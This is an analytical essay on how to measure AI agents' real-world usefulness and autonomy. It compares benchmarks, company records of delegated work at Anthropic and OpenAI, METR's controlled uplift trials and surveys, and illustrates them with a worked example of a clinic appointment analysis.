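Even an AI that usually beats a professional may not be ready to work without review. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness, but argue that high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. GDPval's tasks, like METR's long ones, are already defined when the AI receives them.

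The win rate in a comparison also doesn't measure p, the chance that the result is acceptable. The AI's page on missed appointments might be good enough for the clinics even if the analyst's is better, or it might still be wrong even if it beats the analyst's.

Suppose p is known. Reading every result costs the review time r. Reading none costs nothing when the result is acceptable, but a bad result that slips through costs some amount L more than one that a reviewer catches. If a reviewer would catch every bad result, leaving the work unread pays only when

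(1 − p)L < r

For the clinic analysis, r is 45 minutes. If p is 85%, skipping the review makes sense only if the loss from a bad page is equivalent to less than five hours of the analyst's time. Raising p to 99%, which would look like a modest gain on a leaderboard, raises that limit fifteen-fold, to 75 hours. A clinic group that changes its booking system because of a wrong finding could easily lose more than five hours' worth, and perhaps more than 75.

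People's work wouldn't always pass these tests either. METR's 68% is the most direct measurement, and it comes from changes that had already been good enough to merge. The maintainers were looking at old problems without their usual tools, so the figure may understate how often they would accept such work in practice. In GDPval, the professional's version serves as the reference, and a perfect score would mean that the AI never did worse than a person. Two equally good professionals couldn't do that to each other. If judges call a share s of the comparisons a tie, each of the two wins or ties

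(1 + s)/2

of them. With ties in a fifth of the comparisons, that is 60%, so an AI can be level with professionals at well under 100%.

The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem, since a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first one's work. The fair comparison for Epoch's 65% would be a new employee's first draft, written without asking any questions, and few employers would expect that draft to meet every requirement.

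These comparisons make AI look closer to human performance than the raw scores do. But they don't reduce the need for review, since organisations also review people's work. An AI whose changes maintainers accepted 68% of the time would match the human contributors in METR's study, but a maintainer would still have to read every change.

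## Records of work handed to agents

At work, people choose which tasks to hand to an agent and can step in at any time, and the software often records whether they do. These records reflect real delegation more closely than a benchmark does, but they cover only the tasks people chose to delegate.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The company can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. It timed each turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

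A long turn can have several causes. Suppose the clinic analyst leaves Claude Code running on the appointment records for 40 minutes. The analyst may trust the agent because it handled last month's records well, or may have switched off the default setting that makes Claude Code ask for permission before each action. Or the agent may be repeatedly trying and failing to merge two files. Better models can even shorten turns, since a faster model needs less time for the same work.

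Anthropic doubts that the rise came purely from better models, because the increase was smooth and a new model should have caused a jump. The smoothness isn't conclusive, because users move to a new model gradually and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a jump. The fall after mid-January is stronger evidence, since the models had not become less able. Anthropic suggests that the fall happened because the user base doubled, which brought in different kinds of sessions, and because people returned from the holidays with work projects instead of hobby ones.

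Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on METR's estimate of a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile turn in Anthropic's own data. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent spent working. That difference could account for the whole gap, because an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of nearly five hours in about 42 minutes. The comparison is therefore not evidence of an overhang, though one may still exist.

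### Approving less and interrupting more

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve every action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks.

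These rates are per turn, and a task can take many turns. At the experienced users' rate, 61% of ten-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption if interruptions were independent. A session without interruptions may still have needed help, because Claude often stops on its own to ask for something. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

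| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To get test results or details of a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
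| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops reflect on the agent's ability. An agent may stop because it needs a password to open the clinics' database, or because the analyst changes the requirements halfway, and neither shows a weakness in its analysis. But a count of interventions gives these stops the same weight as a correction to the main finding.

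On the API, where Anthropic sees single actions instead of whole sessions, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but they leave out any later review of the finished work, which API records don't show. Less involvement in complex tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were more reliable at them, since people may find it impractical to approve every step of a long job.

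The study's closest measure to a success rate comes from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. An average of 3.3 could mean that most sessions needed a few interventions, or that many needed none and some needed dozens. Readers can't tell how much of the improvement was in autonomous completion without the success rate for sessions that needed no interventions.

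### What people set agents up to do

Claude Code is mainly a tool for programmers, so Lee and colleagues studied delegation across occupations using skill files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A skill file tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. If the clinics wanted the same analysis every month, the analyst could write down once which records to drop, what counts as a missed appointment and which charts to draw. Lee and colleagues argue that writing a skill file takes more commitment than typing a prompt, so it is better evidence that someone intends to hand over the task.

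They distinguish four layers of exposure, each roughly contained in the one before. They take one existing measure for each of the first three layers and compare these with their own measure of the fourth.

| Layer | What it covers | Measure used | Rank correlation with delegated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What AI could technically do | AI ratings of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning | 0.56 |
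| Availability | What AI tools make possible | Labels from *GPTs are GPTs*, with full credit for added software | 0.47 |
| Observed | What people use AI for | Massenkoff and McCrory's scores of Claude use | 0.26 |
| Delegated | What people have set agents up to do | Skill files on GitHub | – |

A dataset from July 2026 supplied 3.8 million skill files. After removing unusable, non-English, non-work and duplicate files, Lee and colleagues had 887,568. They used a language model to turn the description in each file, and each O*NET task statement, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A task's score is the average similarity between its vector and those of all the skill files:

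(1/N) Σ vₜ · vₛ = vₜ · v̄

Here vₜ is the task's vector, vₛ is a skill file's vector, N is the number of files and v̄ is the average of the skill vectors. The right-hand side uses only v̄ from the skill files, so a task can score well because its wording resembles a typical skill file, even if nobody has written a file for it. That may be why industrial production managers score 0.171, almost the same as technical writers at 0.172. Computer programmers have the highest score, 0.191, and oral surgeons the lowest, 0.041.

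Lee and colleagues think delegation follows capability more closely than use does because people only bother to configure an agent where it works reliably. The difference could also come from the data. At least half of the occupations score zero on the measure of Claude use, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. The capability and availability measures also come from ratings of O*NET task statements, the same text that the GitHub index uses.

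The study's delegation index rises with pay in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay in those that typically require a master's degree or more. The study estimates that doubling the wage is associated with an index 0.025 higher in bachelor's-level occupations and about 0.013 lower in the most educated ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that work in the most educated occupations may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may choose not to codify it. Another likely reason is that some of this work is hands-on medical care. The 20 lowest-scoring occupations include oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists, and people in these jobs are highly educated and mostly well paid. The study adjusts for the 2023 exposure labels, but these may capture only part of this difference.

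The index in *Who Delegates to AI?* finds the occupations whose tasks resemble the skill files, but it doesn't identify the people who delegate. A programmer may have written a file about management analysis, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the files come disproportionately from technically sophisticated early adopters. A file also doesn't record how often anyone used it or whether the agent succeeded, so the clinics' skill file would count the same whether the agent's monthly page was right or included the cancelled appointments every time.

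### Unaided success at OpenAI

Unlike the other sources, OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The estimates cover its own research organisation and come from two accounts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The paper counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

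OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate success in sessions from January to July. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcomes it could determine. The chart of success over time also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose, but in the six months before the account, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded on 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The four to eight hours are an estimate of human time, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took.

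Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier can't judge a fifth of the tasks and finds that half of the rest succeeded. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded. Tasks with a known outcome are also likely to be the easiest to check, such as repairing code until it runs, and agents do best on those tasks.

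OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November with estimates of how often agents succeed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the September description may not fit it, and the two sets of figures should not be combined into one series.

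The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the lower figure as agents failing 75% of complex coding tasks. That description confuses assistance with autonomous completion, because a task that needed one correction from a researcher doesn't count as an unaided success but may still have ended well and saved hours.

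Grouping tasks by how long they take a person can also be misleading for monitoring. A person who watches a training run for three hours may spend most of that time waiting, whereas three hours of writing code involves decisions throughout. If the time estimates include waiting, tasks of very different difficulty end up in the same group.

OpenAI also interviewed researchers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" in staying ahead of AI at coming up with ideas.

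The complaints are compatible with a rising success rate. An agent might find the right bug but fix it in 400 lines where 20 would do. Whether that counts as a success depends on the acceptance standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected a good deal of code for reasons like this, even though it passed its tests. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Respondents evidently find the agents very useful despite the slop, but their answers measure the value of assistance and autonomous completion together.

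The amount of agent activity is even weaker evidence of success. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of agent time. At list prices, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day in October. Both figures rise when a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and keeps one answer, or when an agent runs all night on a failed approach.

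### What Anthropic and Google report about their own research

Other companies' figures look very different because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then rated their level of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

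In August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Work counts as AI-led when AI does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's zero and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents are far more capable. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate, and it depends on whether anybody intervened. Anthropic's index also covers work that nobody delegated, and supervision alone keeps a task out of its top level. If the analyst read the page and changed nothing, the clinic analysis would count as an unaided success at OpenAI but might count only as AI-led at Anthropic. Claude supplied many of Anthropic's ratings, so an outside check would be valuable. METR carried one out, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration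 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives two main findings on AI research: there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Neither is a success rate that can be compared with OpenAI's.

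The two findings are compatible, because agents can complete some tasks autonomously at a high rate without speeding up the work much overall. If agents took over tasks that fill a fifth of researchers' time, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.25 times as fast, even if the agents needed no time. The same arithmetic could apply at OpenAI, where, according to the September account, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

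### When people choose the tasks

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate a change in ability. The overall success rate is a weighted average,

R = Σ wₖ pₖ

where wₖ is the share of delegated tasks of kind k and pₖ is the agent's success rate on them. A better agent raises the pₖ, while researchers change the wₖ. The next table uses invented numbers for an agent that gets only easy and hard tasks.

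| | Easy tasks as share of all delegated | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Same agent, more easy tasks | 90% | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| Better agent, more hard tasks | 20% | 65% | 15% | 25% |

In the second row, the overall rate has risen by half although the agent hasn't improved. In the third, the agent has improved on both kinds of task, but the overall rate is the same as in the first row because people now trust it with harder work.

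OpenAI's figures are consistent with a large effect of this kind. If agents only monitored training runs and wrote serving code, with constant success rates of 79% and 25%, then raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%. That is almost all of the reported increase. The example is extreme, but the direction is plausible, because OpenAI's September account lists monitoring among the kinds of agent use that grew notably between January and August.

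The same account says that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would push the rate down. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October could still be harder than a three-hour task in March. Models also improved a great deal on fixed sets of tasks over the same months, so some of the doubling probably came from better agents, but the published figures don't show how much. The same doubt applies to comparisons, such as Naam's, that treat companies' internal success rates as a measure of ability and compare them with benchmark trends.

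People don't delegate only what they expect to succeed, either. If an attempt costs i + r for instruction and review, and the person redoes the work by hand after a failure, delegating saves time on average whenever

p > (i + r)/T

If instruction and review take an hour, the analyst should delegate the four-hour clinic analysis when the chance of success is above 25%. If a skill file and a quick check against the clinics' own totals cut that hour to 20 minutes, delegation is worthwhile above about 8%, provided the quick check catches the errors that matter. The analyst would then start delegating work that will probably fail, and the recorded success rate could drop even though the agent is as good as before and more useful.

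To separate the agent's ability from people's choices about what to delegate, a company could have its current agent redo a sample of March's tasks, using the files as they were in March. It could also recalculate October's rate using March's mix of work, though this wouldn't account for tasks getting harder within each kind of work. Ideally, it would give agents some tasks chosen at random, whether or not anyone would have delegated them.

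That last test would also cover the tasks that people keep for themselves. Suppose researchers delegate 60% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and the agent succeeds on 46% of those. If it would do no better on the tasks they keep, it could complete between 28% and 46% of all such tasks alone. The figure would be 28% if it would fail every task the researchers kept, and 46% if their choices were unrelated to what it can do.

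## Controlled trials of people working with AI

A company's records of delegated work don't show how long people would have needed without the agent. A controlled trial can estimate this by randomly assigning which people may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough people and tasks, the groups are otherwise similar, so the difference between their results estimates the average effect of access to AI.

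Researchers usually let participants decide how much of the task to give the AI. Someone with access may hand over the whole task, ask for one line of code or never use the AI. A trial therefore measures the uplift from AI however participants chose to use it, which can be very different from what the AI could have done alone.

### Why uplift and autonomy can come apart

Suppose the clinics let chance decide which analysts may use AI for the four-hour analysis of missed appointments. A cautious analyst spends 15 minutes on the instruction and 2 hours 45 minutes checking every number in the result. The AI's page is acceptable three times in four, and otherwise the analyst redoes the work by hand. The average time is

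3 hours + ¼ × 4 hours = 4 hours

The trial would show no effect, although the AI completes three quarters of the analyses alone. It would also show no effect if the analysts ignored the AI.

Suppose the AI always counts cancelled appointments as missed, so its page is never acceptable. An analyst who knows about the error spends 15 minutes writing the instruction, 45 reviewing the page and 30 correcting it. The work takes an hour and a half instead of four hours, so the AI saves over 60% of the analyst's time even though it never completes an acceptable analysis alone.

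Some tools are designed so that they can't complete a task alone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied one in *Generative AI at Work*, which covers 5,172 customer-support workers. The tool followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The researchers think the tool passed the habits of the best workers on to beginners. The company introduced the tool in stages, and the researchers compared workers who had it with those still waiting for it, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study didn't measure how many customers the AI could have helped by itself, because it never answered customers directly.

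### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on work that developers had chosen themselves. Their employer, METR, paid 16 developers $150 an hour. These developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

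Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The recorded times include time spent on changes that other developers asked for in review, so in both groups the work generally had to meet the project's standard.

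The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, so developers took longer when they could use AI. The plain averages differed by more, 34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this using forecasts developers had made before each flip.

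The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. That belief implies that an issue that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 149 minutes without it, but the trial's estimate is 100. The developers could judge issues in general reasonably well, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Outside experts were further off about the effect of AI, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%, although the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy.

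Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation, because the developers who had used Cursor before (fewer than half) were slowed down about as much as the others.

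Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in several of the same projects, often got the core of a solution right but, as in METR's code reviews, left it unfinished. The models that failed to save the developers time could therefore do a substantial part of the work without them. The trial also gave developers little chance to delegate, because the researchers asked them to submit issues of at most two hours and to split up longer ones, so a person had already divided the work before the AI saw any of it.

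Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers faster. Becker and colleagues cite one in which it cut the time to write a simple web server by 56%. That task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Field studies found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers defined the issues before random assignment, so AI couldn't inflate the count.

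It is very uncertain how far the slowdown applies elsewhere. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their effects varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more. On those assumptions, the probability of a slowdown on average was 66% to 79%, but a large speedup in another setting would not contradict the METR result.

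### When developers refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR considered the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, and it published the estimates with that warning (METR, 2026).

| Period and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
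| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

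If developers hold back tasks on which AI would save them a lot of time, the trial underestimates the average saving. Suppose that, out of 100 equally long tasks, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks with large savings, the average among the remaining 70 is only 11%. Randomisation can't correct this bias, because it happens after the developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

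Developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Agents made it hard to record how long each issue took. A developer who starts an agent on one issue often works on another while waiting, and it isn't obvious which issue those minutes belong to. The trial compared single issues done with and without AI, so it could miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

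METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. Both new intervals include zero, so this conclusion depends more on the likely direction of the bias and on what participants told the researchers than on the estimates. These are reasonable grounds for believing there is some speedup, but they don't show how large it is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour large effects, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. If those values are as generous as intended, the selection would have hidden a moderate gain rather than a tenfold one, but nobody has data on the tasks that developers held back to check this.

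METR considered several new designs. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing their tasks.

### One task, two models

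METR has since tried that last design in a pilot that also removed the need for anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR published on 30 November 2026, describes the pilot. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

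People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. Since everyone worked on the same script, participants could not leave out the tasks on which AI helps most. The script's running time is also a better outcome measure than developers' impressions of how fast they worked.

This design compares two AIs, so it doesn't directly measure the uplift over working by hand. Calculating that would require multiplying 1.8 by the uplift Opus 4.6 gives on the same script, and the 2025 trial showed that such a factor can be below one. One optimisation task also can't represent research in general, where people must decide what is worth optimising.

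A speedup in hours may also correspond to a small difference in the final product. For example, a slow script often gets harder to improve after the first few changes. If each doubling of working time removed another 10% of the original running time, working 1.8 times as fast for the same number of hours would remove slightly less than another 10%. That might matter a great deal for a script that runs every day, but very little for one that runs once.

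The figure of 1.8 doesn't measure how the work was divided either. It measures how much better Fable 5 does the task than Opus 4.6 if the AI found every improvement while the participant watched, or how much better it is as an assistant if the participants had the ideas and the AI wrote the code. METR counted active human hours, so if a participant had instructed the AI for 15 minutes and then left it alone to match the older model's eight-hour result, the speedup could have been 32-fold. A figure of 1.8 suggests that people stayed busy for hours, but their work may not have been needed.

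### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

Trials are expensive, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Amy Deng, the researcher, divided this estimate by the time the person spent, much as Anthropic does to calculate speedups from chat logs. The resulting ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

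Deng regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The judge usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work, and it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. People also did things they would have skipped without AI. In eight pieces of work that one staff member reviewed, these extras made up about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take without AI. Deng counted human time only in ten-minute windows with at least one typed message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code might not be counted.

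Even an accurate speedup ratio applies only to the hours people spend with the agent. If someone codes with it for four hours at a fourfold speedup and spends four more in meetings, the day contains 20 hours' worth of work instead of eight, an overall gain of 2.5-fold.

Unlike METR's trials of single issues, the transcripts show when people run several agents at once. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six mostly ran one. This could be a large source of uplift, though the extra agents may have been doing the less valuable work. Epoch AI applied similar AI estimates to OpenAI's public Codex code. It estimated that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. The time without AI is just as uncertain in these estimates. Kwa (2026) infers that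 coding agents more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, based on how much code its staff merge, but colleagues at METR disagree.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times on three questions about the value of their work and 3 times on a question about speed. People can work much faster without producing much more value, for example if they use AI to build an interactive dashboard they didn't need.

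In work on task substitution, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value. Suppose the clinic analyst used to do ten four-hour analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, each takes three hours, and the analyst spends the ten hours saved on five dashboards that would have taken 20 hours each by hand. The speedup is 1.33-fold on the old tasks and 3.5-fold on the new mix, which would have taken 140 hours without AI. If the clinics value a dashboard as much as an analysis, the gain in value is 1.5-fold. If a survey question doesn't specify which kind of uplift to report, respondents could give any of the three answers.

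The survey's respondents estimated in retrospect that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times, though that month falls within the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the respondents were different people doing different work, but the developers in the trial also felt faster when they were measured as slower. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

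The survey is still useful for tracking what people believe, and it covers far more kinds of work than the trials do. But its medians are weak evidence of how much AI actually helps people, and no evidence of whether it can complete tasks alone.

### People, AI and both together

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that also tested the AI alone. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

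The losses were mainly in decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review, and pairs did better when they had to create something. Pairs also tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule the AI. In most of these experiments, people judged single cases with older systems, so the results are a poor guide to how someone works with an agent over several days.

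A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model. Fifty doctors worked through written case descriptions. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual references scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would therefore have understated how well GPT-4 could diagnose these cases. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could do a doctor's job, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

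A trial needs three groups to measure both assistance and autonomy: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The invented figures below show the share of tasks on which each group produced an acceptable result.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is only an assistant | 60% | 5% | 80% | 20 points |
| AI does the work, people add nothing | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
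| AI could do the work, people ignore it | 60% | 80% | 60% | none |

Without an AI-alone arm, researchers can't distinguish the top two cases and would see nothing of interest in the last. With all three arms, the AI-alone column measures autonomous completion, and the difference between the combined and AI-alone columns shows what people still contribute.

The tasks should be a random sample of real work. Reviewers should apply the same acceptance standard to every result without knowing which arm produced it. The researchers should also record human hours, because people may spend hours checking the AI's work without improving it. When the AI fails alone, the researchers could time a person repairing its work, to distinguish results that need ten minutes of correction from those that need to be redone.

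METR's script would suit such a trial, since a computer can time the result and the AI-alone arm would need no participants. The people-alone arm is harder to fill, as METR's second experiment showed. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating the time without AI and measuring only how long people take with the latest model. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost around $10,000 per model, or about $200 an hour. It estimates that one of its example tasks, writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, would take 80 hours without AI. At the same rate, paying one person to do that by hand would cost $16,000, more than all fifty tasks with AI.

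The saving again depends on guesses about how long tasks would take without AI. The developers in the 2025 trial in effect overestimated this time by about half, and the same error here would make AI appear to give a 1.5-fold speedup when it gave none. Researchers could limit this risk by timing people without AI on a few of the shorter tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the results with the estimates.

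## Why the measures disagree

An AI can look very capable on one of these measures and unreliable on another, even if both are accurate. Suppose the clinic analyst delegates the four-hour analysis, reviews the page and redoes the work by hand if the page isn't acceptable. On average, this takes the analyst

i + r + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time on average when the AI's success rate, p, is above (i + r)/T, where i is the time a person spends writing the instruction, r is the time spent reviewing the result, and T is the time the person would take to do the task alone. For a 4-hour task with 15 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes of review, the break-even rate is about 19%. At a success rate of 70%, the person spends an average of 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.95 hours.

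### One analysis, many results

The next table shows what each kind of evidence would record for this analysis. The horizons use the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example and assume the analysis resembles the benchmark tasks.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposure rating | Exposed, since 1.95 hours is less than half of four |
| Usage log | "Directive", with an apparent speedup of 16 times if the conversation took 15 minutes |
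| Benchmark, 50% horizon | About 11 hours |
| Benchmark, 80% horizon | About 2 hours |
| Professional review | 70% of pages acceptable |
| Controlled trial | Speedup of about 2 times |
| Ten analyses in a row with nobody checking | All ten acceptable less than 3% of the time |

The twofold speedup matters to a manager who wants the analyst to get through more work, while the last row matters to one who wants to stop paying for review. That row gives the chance that all ten analyses succeed, which is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. If the AI failed only on analyses that involve merged clinics, ten analyses of single clinics would all succeed.

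The formula leaves out partial credit, retries and errors that the reviewer misses. Partial credit makes delegation more attractive. If the analyst can repair a bad page in an hour instead of starting from scratch, the average falls from 1.95 hours to 1.05.

Retries can lower or raise the average time. Suppose the analyst asks the AI to try once more before redoing the work. If failures are random, the average falls to about 1.3 hours. If the AI fails on the same analyses every time, the second attempt is wasted and the average rises to about 2.2 hours, which no longer passes the halving test.

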